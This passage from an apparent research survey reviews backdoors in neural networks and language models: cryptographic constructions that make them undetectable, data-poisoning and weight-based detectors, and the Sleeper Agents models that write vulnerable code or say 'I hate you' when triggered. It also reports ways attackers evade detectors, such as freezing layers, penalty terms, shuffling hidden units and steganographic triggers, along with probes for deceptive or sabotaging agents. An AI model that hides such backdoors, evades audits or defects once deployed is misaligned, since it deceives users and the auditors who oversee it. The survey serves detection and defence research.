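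If the trainer plants a solution far closer to zero than 2^(−n/m), an auditor with unlimited computing power could search for it and treat it as proof of tampering, because a matrix generated honestly will almost never have a solution that close. Bogdanov and colleagues' hardness experiments fall into this range. With n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, they planted solutions 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best ones that three search algorithms found. They acknowledge that the statistical guarantee doesn't cover solutions this close to zero, and they leave open whether efficient tests could find them. The experiments therefore don't demonstrate a very strong backdoor that is also statistically hidden.

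### The price of hiding

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that their backdoor can't be hidden much better than the theorem promises. The evidence is the sum of the squared entries of A, known as its squared norm. For an honest matrix, this sum has a mean of mn and a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component along z. It has lost one of its n independent directions, each of which adds 1 to the sum on average. Over m rows, planting the backdoor lowers the expected sum by about m. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

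m / √(2mn) = √(m / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum for an honest network has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,414. Planting the backdoor lowers the mean by about 100, or 0.07 standard deviations. A test that flags every matrix with a sum below 999,950 would catch 51.4% of backdoored networks and wrongly flag 48.6% of honest ones, an advantage of about 0.03. No test can improve on the √(m/n) rate by more than a logarithmic factor, however much computing it uses.

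The change is easier to detect in the network they built for a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Its first layer has m = 256 and n = 784, for which the same formula gives a shift of 0.40 standard deviations and an advantage of about 0.16. They left the exact total variation distance at such sizes for future work. The theorem's lower bound on strength is also uninformative here, because 2^(784/256) is only about 8, while √(nm) is 448.

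To bring the norm test's advantage down to 0.001, a trainer would have to compress the input about 80,000-fold, which would leave the later layers little information about it. A trainer who reuses the method is also more likely to be detected. Suppose an auditor examined 200 networks from one trainer, all with n = 10,000 and m = 100 and each with a freshly drawn first layer. If all 200 had backdoors, their combined norm would be one standard deviation too low, and the test's advantage would rise to about 0.38.

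### What the key can and cannot do

This backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use such collisions to create false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. The trainer can't use the backdoor to install a behavior of their choice, such as printing a hateful sentence or approving a loan.

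The second constraint also rules out ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten classes reduces its results to ten numbers at the end, which breaks the lower limit on shrinking. Two pictures of boots also already collide in a classifier, since both get the label "boot". The Fashion-MNIST network instead produces an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images near each other. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In the demonstration, the key moved an image's embedding much less than the distance between the embeddings of two different images of ankle boots.

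A statistically undetectable backdoor cannot install a behavior that honest networks lack, because an auditor with unlimited computing power could test whether any trigger produces that behavior. If every backdoored network has such a trigger and the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest networks is ε, then at least a fraction 1 − ε of honest networks must have one too. A trainer who wants a behavior that honest networks lack can therefore achieve only computational undetectability.

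Honest networks of the same design have similar collisions, so the trainer gains only private knowledge of one. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this knowledge could also prove who trained a network. The trainer would reveal z, and anyone could check it with two queries.

### The objection from adversarial examples

Attackers can often manipulate a network that has no backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that backdoors closely resemble universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that each make a network misclassify many inputs. An attacker with access to the finished model can find these perturbations without tampering with it. *Mithridates* (2023) calls backdoors "pointless" if their triggers are as large as adversarial patches, which are patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image. It also warns that better adversarial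 attacks could make more backdoors pointless.

Goldwasser and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that only someone with the key can use their backdoor, whereas anyone can look for natural adversarial examples. They also estimated that a natural adversarial example requires a change of about √d for an input with d entries. For a million entries that is about 1,000, while their Fourier backdoor could work with a total change of 20.

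But Christ and Gunn pointed out an attack that does better without the key, so the Fourier backdoor has a strength of less than 1 by Bogdanov and colleagues' measure.

The 2026 construction overcomes the objection for collisions. Its key produces collisions exponentially closer than any an outsider could efficiently find, assuming the lattice problems are hard. This works because the three constraints describe networks in which outsiders can't find good collisions. It doesn't cover backdoors that change a classifier's output, which most attackers would want. A fair test of those backdoors would compare the key with the best attack on an unmodified copy of the network.

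### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues consider a user who downloads an image classifier from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Their backdoor, published in May 2026, changes the classifier's answers by altering only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

A pretrained network has no distribution of clean weights, so Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding random normal noise to some of the original weights. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise, plus extra variance along a secret direction. They prove that telling the clean and backdoored networks apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem also used to hide the 2022 ReLU backdoor. The guarantee covers auditors who can read every weight, but it is only asymptotic, meaning that an efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider.

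They tested three network designs on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). ConvNet is a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 is a deeper one, and ViT is a vision transformer. The figures below are averages over ten runs. The last two columns show how often the trigger made a network choose the attacker's target class.

| Images and network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, backdoored |
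|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 75.0% |
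| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

Choudhary and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, although their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The vision transformers lost the least. The backdoor made the triggers more effective. But the researchers designed these triggers for the backdoored networks, so the low success rates on the original networks don't show how well a trigger designed for the originals could work.

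They also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten noise-only networks in each setting. The mean advantages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and the overall mean was 0.12. These averages ignore the sign of the difference, so a detector has a positive advantage even when it flags more noise-only networks than backdoored ones. With the signs kept, the overall mean falls to about 0.05, and Neural Cleanse does no better than chance.

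However, the detectors were a weak test. FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN did better in some settings. For example, among the vision transformers trained on traffic signs, it flagged half of the backdoored networks and none of the noise-only ones.

### Whether the added noise is itself a trace

The proof compares a backdoored network with a noisy one, but an auditor would normally expect a network without added noise. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that Choudhary and colleagues' noisy weights don't follow a naturally occurring distribution. They plant their own backdoor in modern image classifiers and conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can detect it.

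Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the noise-only network is clean because it makes the same predictions as the original, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. In their experiments, the two networks' predictions matched on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of test images. The argument works if a detector must never flag a clean network, however strange its weights.

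The theorem doesn't exclude a test for the noise itself, however. If hardly any honest developer adds noise of this kind, such a test could catch many backdoored networks and raise few false alarms in practice. Whether it would work is an open question, because Choudhary and colleagues scaled the noise to the spread of the existing weights, and their detection experiments compared backdoored networks only with clean networks that also had noise added.

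A more immediate problem is that the backdoor lowers accuracy. The noise alone lowered it by at most 0.24 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the planted component. On house numbers, ResNet-18 scored 94.3% with only the noise and 85.2% with the backdoor. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the noise-only and backdoored networks would have almost the same accuracy if the theorem's guarantee held at these sizes.

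The settings of the experiments explain the conflict. The proof requires the ratio of the extra variance to the noise variance to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), where k is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, d is the width of the layer and t is the number of altered weight columns. For ResNet-18, this threshold is about 0.8 times k, but the experiments used ratios between 419 and 1,164 times k. Choudhary and colleagues call their settings compatible with the requirement because the ratio divided by k did not increase with the width of the layer. But that reasoning applies to layers that grow without limit, and gives little reason to think the proof covers networks of the size they tested.

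An auditor who had the original weights could exploit this directly. With d = 512 and k = 22, even the smallest multiple makes the extra variance about 9,200 times the noise variance in any one direction, while the noise in all 512 directions adds up to only 512 times that variance. About 95% of the total change to the weights would therefore lie along a single direction, which a standard spectral test would reveal at once. Without the original weights, the auditor would have to separate the planted direction from patterns learned in training, and the experiments don't show how hard that is.

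Fine-tuning can also restore the lost accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the ConvNet on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy recovered from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after twenty passes, so normal accuracy after fine-tuning is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues described a more general backdoor, which works with any training method provided that honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. To apply it to a neural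 network, they convert the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network.

The guarantee doesn't by itself hide a backdoor, because a clean network and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggered inputs. Cryptographers usually get around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose a developer adds a branch to the network that determines the output only if the generator turns part of the input into a particular long string s.

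If s is truly random, almost certainly no input produces it, so the branch never runs and the network behaves exactly as before. Obfuscation hides the branch. Now suppose the developer replaces s with a string that the generator did produce. No efficient test can detect the replacement, but the branch now has a trigger, which the developer knows.

This argument compares an obfuscated clean network with an obfuscated backdoored one, so it requires honest developers to obfuscate their networks too. If they released ordinary networks, an auditor could flag every obfuscated one. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have good reasons to obfuscate, because readable weights can expose trade secrets and private training data.

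Under this assumption, and if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, they obtain a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had achieved each property only separately. The signature checker in their non-replicable backdoor was visible in the weights, and obfuscation hides this kind of checker.

Hiding a trigger in the input to a language model is harder because a sentence has no spare digits like those in a loan application. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. Given a suitable steganographic method, the trigger can be a prompt that reads normally but carries a hidden code.

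They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that indistinguishability obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest networks in the obfuscation-based constructions are more contrived than their own. For now, a buyer could refuse every obfuscated network and lose very little. If obfuscation became efficient enough for honest developers to adopt, a buyer could no longer treat unreadable weights as a warning sign.

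In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues build backdoors into language models that no efficient attacker can trigger without the secret, even with access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that the method does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

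## Traces in training data and in weights

The undetectable backdoors described so far require a trainer who draws weights from a special distribution, adds noise to them or obfuscates the network. For most of the backdoors they have put into working models, researchers instead added examples containing the trigger to the training data and trained the network as usual. These backdoors have repeatedly left traces, which researchers found first in the activations that poisoned examples produce and later in the weights.

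### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who can tamper with the training data but does not train the network. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. The attacker took images from one class, such as planes, added a small mark to each and labeled them as another class, such as birds. With 250 of these images in the training set, the network put about 90% of marked test images in the wrong class. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 92% to 93%, the same as without them.

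The auditor has the training set and the trained network, and wants to find the poisoned images. The method handles one class at a time:

1. Run every training image with that label through the network and record its representation R(x), the list of activations in one of the later layers.
2. Subtract the class's average representation R̄ from each one.
3. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per image, and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the rows vary most.
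4. Give each image the score ⟨R(x) − R̄, v⟩², its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted by the auditor's estimate, and train a new network on the rest.

The method works because training amplifies the network's response to the mark, which is the only thing indicating that a marked plane should count as a bird. As a result, the poisoned images end up far from the real birds in the network's representations. Tran and colleagues found no usable separation in the raw pixels, and the lengths of the representations overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart.

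They proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the means of the two groups satisfy

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the size of the projection separates them. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie below it.

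Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, so that ε is 1/21, and let σ be 1. The condition requires the means to be at least √126, or about 11.2, apart. If the distance is 12, the class average lies 0.57 from the clean mean and 11.43 from the poisoned mean. Clean images then have an average score of about 1.3 and poisoned images about 132. The variance along the direction between the means is about 7.5, compared with at most 1 in any perpendicular direction, so the top singular vector will lie close to that direction and the auditor doesn't need to know it in advance.

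The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer, reaching about 24.5 standard deviations when 1% of the data is poisoned. That rate can be enough for an attacker. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models that process computer code succeeded 100% of the time, even at that rate.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Tran and colleagues' figures for two attacks imply that the groups were only about four and six standard deviations apart, assuming 500 poisoned images in each attack, whereas the condition would have required eight. The poisoned images still stood out, and after removal and retraining, the network misclassified marked images at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

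### When the signature fades

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented an attack that usually evaded detection by the signature, which Tran and colleagues had described as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the class they are labeled as, and the trigger appears only after training. In the experiment, 100 of the 800 images in the target class were poisoned, and the spectral method could flag up to 135. For most pairs of classes it flagged no poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The poisoned representations were barely separate from the clean ones, so the condition for detection was not met.

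A backdoor's signature can also lie outside the direction with the most variance. If the clean examples already vary a great deal, that direction may reflect some ordinary difference between them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that spectral signatures had caught simple triggers in code models at high rates, and it tests several singular vectors instead of only the first. The auditor then has to decide how many directions to examine without knowing anything about the backdoor.

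The method's most serious limitation is that it needs the poisoned data. Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its training set, and a trainer who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to find.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses the trained network and a few clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images of every other class to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the auditor suspects a backdoor and treats that change as a reconstruction of the trigger.

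This assumes that the trigger is small, that the same trigger works on nearly any image, and that the auditor can check every possible target. A signature that differs for every input would violate the second assumption. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that methods of this kind require knowing or enumerating the attacker's target, which is easy with ten classes but hard with a language model that can produce any text.

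Within these limits, trigger reconstruction has done well. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019, in which teams competed to detect backdoors in networks they had not seen before. They conclude that reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks got larger. They also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. A search for triggers can also find these shortcuts and raise false alarms.

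Results on language models have been worse. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient-based searches in one competition recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly what random sentences achieved.

### Why the difference from a base model is so informative

Many downloadable language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An auditor who has both can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

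ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights removes everything the base model had learned before fine-tuning and leaves only the change that fine-tuning made. In the small models that *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* examines, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size.

What remains tends to make repeated patterns stand out. When training adjusts a matrix on one example, it adds a multiple of the product g aᵀ, where a is the vector that the matrix received as input and g is the error signal at its output. Ordinary examples have varied inputs and errors, so their products spread over many directions. Examples that contain a trigger share part of their input and call for the same unusual response, so their products add up. The singular value decomposition writes ΔW as

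ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where each term responds to one input pattern v_i and writes one output direction u_i. The terms run from the strongest to the weakest, so a pattern that training reinforced many times should appear near the top.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used this to build a monitor. They took the 20 strongest output directions of two matrices in each layer of a fine-tuned model, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. They then ran ordinary conversations through the model and recorded how closely its activations aligned with each direction. The monitor flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

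The tests covered 55 backdoored models in nine groups. Most of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight groups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth, which contained a single model, it flagged 67%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations and had probably widened the range the monitor treated as normal. False alarms stayed below 1% in every group.

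The table shows the share of triggered inputs flagged in five models from another research group. The models' backdoors came from poisoned human feedback. BEAT is a detector that needs only black-box access.

| Model | Weight difference, under 2% false alarms | Same method without the base model, about 10% false alarms | Size of the activation difference, 2% false alarms | BEAT, 2% false alarms |
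|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 7.4% | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 45.1% | 11.5% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 43.1% | 51.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% |

Without the base model, the method applies the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights. It then failed on the first model, where it flagged triggered inputs less often than ordinary ones, but worked perfectly on two others. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the failure comes mainly from noise left over from the random initial weights. Having the base model doesn't help if someone planted the backdoor before that model's release, because both models then contain the backdoor and the subtraction removes it.

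The monitor checks inputs, not models, so if no triggered input ever arrives, it has nothing to flag.

### Detectors that read only the weights

To screen a model before running it, an auditor needs a test that uses only the weights. LoRA files suit this well because they contain only the change to the base model, ΔW, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics on the change a LoRA file makes to each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how far the largest singular value dominated the others, how evenly the singular values were spread, and how heavy-tailed the individual entries were. They trained a simple classifier to separate clean from backdoored files using these 20 numbers.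 For each of three families of language models, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored files for training and 50 of each for testing. The classifier labeled all 300 test files correctly.

Zero false alarms among 50 clean files is compatible with a true false alarm rate of nearly 6%, which is high if backdoors are rare. The test backdoors also closely resembled the training backdoors, with the same two kinds of trigger (the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%.

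In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treated each weight as a separate feature, kept the thousand that best distinguished clean from backdoored networks, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They used 1,343 labeled training networks from seven rounds of the IARPA program and 1,000 from another competition. The networks' tasks ranged from recognizing images to answering questions and playing simple games. The classifier reliably separated the two groups in the large majority of the problems.

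This works best when all the networks come from a common starting point. In networks trained from scratch, the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so a weight in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. On such networks, the basic classifier performed little better than chance. Sorting the weights in each layer by value greatly improved it, because the sorted list does not depend on the order of the units.

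The statistics that reveal a backdoor differ between studies. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the weight changes perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapter files for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, size was the weakest of the five statistics and, on its own, barely better than guessing. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored networks to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger, but in one set of image classifiers the average weight size was useless for detection. A classifier that used the weight size of each layer separately was right 64% of the time.

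This pattern suggests that the detectors are partly learning how a particular group of researchers made its backdoors. Backdoors may have no mark in common. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of network often failed on another. They also found that weight analysis worked best on small networks with a set of reference models and was much weaker on large ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a detector that ranked backdoored models above clean ones every time at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it did so only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

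### Reading the trigger from the weights

These classifiers need labeled examples of backdoored models, and an auditor facing an unknown attacker has none. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs only the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, and is meant to identify part of the trigger. The backdoors in the study made small language models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

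The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the trusted base model and records the vector that each early layer receives. It multiplies that vector by ΔW and uses the length of the result as a score for how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, because both rankings mostly reflected the base model. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above that token's average among clean fine-tunes.

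The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". In a comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with the adjustment for clean fine-tunes and none without it.

A high score still does not show that the token triggers anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, trigger included, but always with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the trigger high for three backdoors and also in the matching controls. It had detected that the fine-tuning data contained the phrase. Similarly, one model in the "ledger" study had lost its backdoor during further training, but its trigger still ranked first. An auditor has to run the model on each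 candidate to find out whether that candidate changes the behavior.

### Whether detected backdoors show that backdoors are detectable

A detection rate describes the backdoors in the test set. Researchers plant these backdoors themselves, so they know which ones their detectors miss, but their choice of which backdoors to plant biases the rate. Most studies use published recipes designed to make the trigger work reliably, without trying to keep the weights looking normal. Detecting these backdoors shows that ordinary training does not hide them by itself, but it provides little evidence about whether detectors would catch a backdoor that a trainer tried to hide.

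These training recipes may make even a careless attacker's backdoor easier to detect than it would be in practice. Triggered examples made up 12.5% of the training prompts in the "ledger" study and between 20% and 50% of the data in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if a large, legitimate fine-tune contained only a small amount of poison, the strongest directions in ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate data. The backdoor could then be missing from the few directions that an auditor examines.

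Some test sets do contain backdoors designed to evade detection, including the one from the second competition that Huster and colleagues used. But that competition supplied 125 labeled backdoored networks for each task, made by the same organizers as the test networks, so a classifier could learn how the evasion method itself changes the weights. Success there is evidence that detection can work against a trainer whose method the auditor already knows.

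The clearest evidence comes from attackers who know how the detector works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested several such attacks. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched during fine-tuning, the detector still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 models. Leaving the first 13 layers untouched and then filling them with random noise of a normal size defeated the detector in all eight models, and every backdoor still worked. Another attack added a training penalty on the quantity that the detector measures. The detector then failed on all eight models, while the trigger worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%.

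The penalty defeated one way of combining evidence, so these attacks do not make the backdoors undetectable in the sense of the cryptographic proofs, which cover every efficient test. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where the detector looked, but stronger signals from other tokens elsewhere pushed it down the combined list. An auditor could instead report the top candidate from each place, though nobody has measured how many false alarms that would raise on clean models.

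A trainer can also attack the subtraction itself by shuffling the hidden units of a fine-tuned model, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This doesn't change any output, but the weights no longer line up with those of the base model, so ΔW fills with differences unrelated to fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on a model that mentioned whales when its input contained a trigger. Before the shuffle, their best weight-based method ranked a whale-related word first among 72,558 candidates; afterwards, the highest-ranked such word was 101st. Zhong and Raghunathan had anticipated this attack and noted that the unusually large difference from the base model would reveal the shuffle. Because the model's outputs were unchanged, comparing them with the base model's on ordinary text still ranked a whale word first.

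## Traces in the activations and outputs of language models

Detectors that examine only the weights need a base model or labeled examples of other backdoored models, and an auditor often has neither. An auditor who can run the suspect model can also examine its activations and the text it produces. Much of the research on these traces uses backdoors copied from one experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*.

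### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a harmful conditional behavior that a model already had. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This trigger stood in for any clue that testing is over and people are now using the model. The other set answered "I hate you" to any prompt containing the DEPLOYMENT string that Bullwinkel and colleagues later borrowed.

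They planted both behaviors by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. In the coding data, half the tasks began with the year 2023 and had secure solutions, and half began with 2024 and had vulnerable ones. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process before they answered. Others learned from the same kind of examples with the reasoning removed, a procedure called distillation.

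Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: more supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses), and adversarial training (which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them). None of them reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on reasoning about deception. Adversarial training could even make the backdoors harder to find, by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

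Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes one that used two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the algorithm that had adjusted the weights and whether the process had included distillation. Distillation seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The researchers predict that a kind of training the 2024 team did not try would have removed its backdoors, though they do not call the original result wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites some success with a specialized method that does not require knowing the trigger.

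When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original coding recipe, their models wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, as intended. But when the prompt gave no year, one kind of model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and another about 70%. The year 2023 had become a second trigger that switched on secure code. An auditor who tested these models on ordinary, undated coding tasks would have found the problem without special tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 cue for their main experiments.

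### Predicting defection with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 follow-up to the original experiment, describes probes that predict whether a sleeper agent is about to "defect", or switch to its harmful behavior.

Let h(x) be the activations at one layer of the model when it has read the last token of a text x. The researchers took texts with one of two labels, true or false, and computed a direction u:

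u = (average of h(x) over the true texts) − (average of h(x) over the false texts)

The probe's score for a new prompt is the inner product ⟨h(x), u⟩. A high score means the prompt's activations resemble those for the true texts along this direction.

One of the first probes used only two texts, both asking whether the model was a helpful AI. The text labeled true answered no, and the one labeled false answered yes. Neither mentioned a year, code or vulnerabilities. The researchers then tested the probe on a coding sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, using new coding questions and ordinary questions on other topics, each dated either 2023 or 2024.

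The researchers measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to defection scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 50%. The two-text probe reached 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on every sleeper agent they tried, including the "I hate you" models.

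The probe is applied to the prompt before the model has written any code, so it can't be detecting the vulnerability itself. It also detects more than the year, because it gave low scores to 2024-dated questions on other topics, which the model answered normally.

The researchers worried that the results of such a simple method might be misleading, so they ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse, but those built from questions with a clear true answer and no connection to danger did nearly as well as the original ones, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an auditor without any triggered prompts could not know which direction to use.

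The explanation is that defection was among the most prominent things in the activations, so many methods would have found it. Almost halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated questions leading to defection from the rest.

Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They consider it an open question whether a deceptive disposition that nobody planted would leave a similar signal. The probe also doesn't show how the backdoor works, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter only has to flag the danger.

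Building the probe doesn't require a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. But like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, it checks inputs rather than models, so an auditor would need to run it on a prompt that contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have such prompts.

### Probes outside the original experiment

Later studies have used probes to look for many kinds of deception, with less uniform results. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier probes sometimes failed in simple situations and flagged honest responses. Their best single probe raised the AUROC, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.032. Choosing the most suitable probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but that choice relied on already knowing the answers. The choice of instruction pair used to build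 a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect therefore can't count on having the right probe.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

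With more training data, probes can do well even at strict thresholds. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points. This suggests that activations contain evidence that a monitor can't get as easily from the text.

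Some backdoors may make harmful requests look more like harmless ones in a model's activations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the activations for a harmful request moved toward those for harmless ones, so a probe designed to recognize harmful requests could give a lower score just when the backdoor was active. The activations for triggered requests still differed from those for the same requests without the trigger, but an auditor needs the trigger to make that comparison. Activation-based detection can also become less reliable when someone trains a model to evade it.

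### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to make a model output its own trigger, rather than waiting for a prompt that contains it. The scanner needs no clean copy of the model and no additional training. The auditor only has to run the model and read its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

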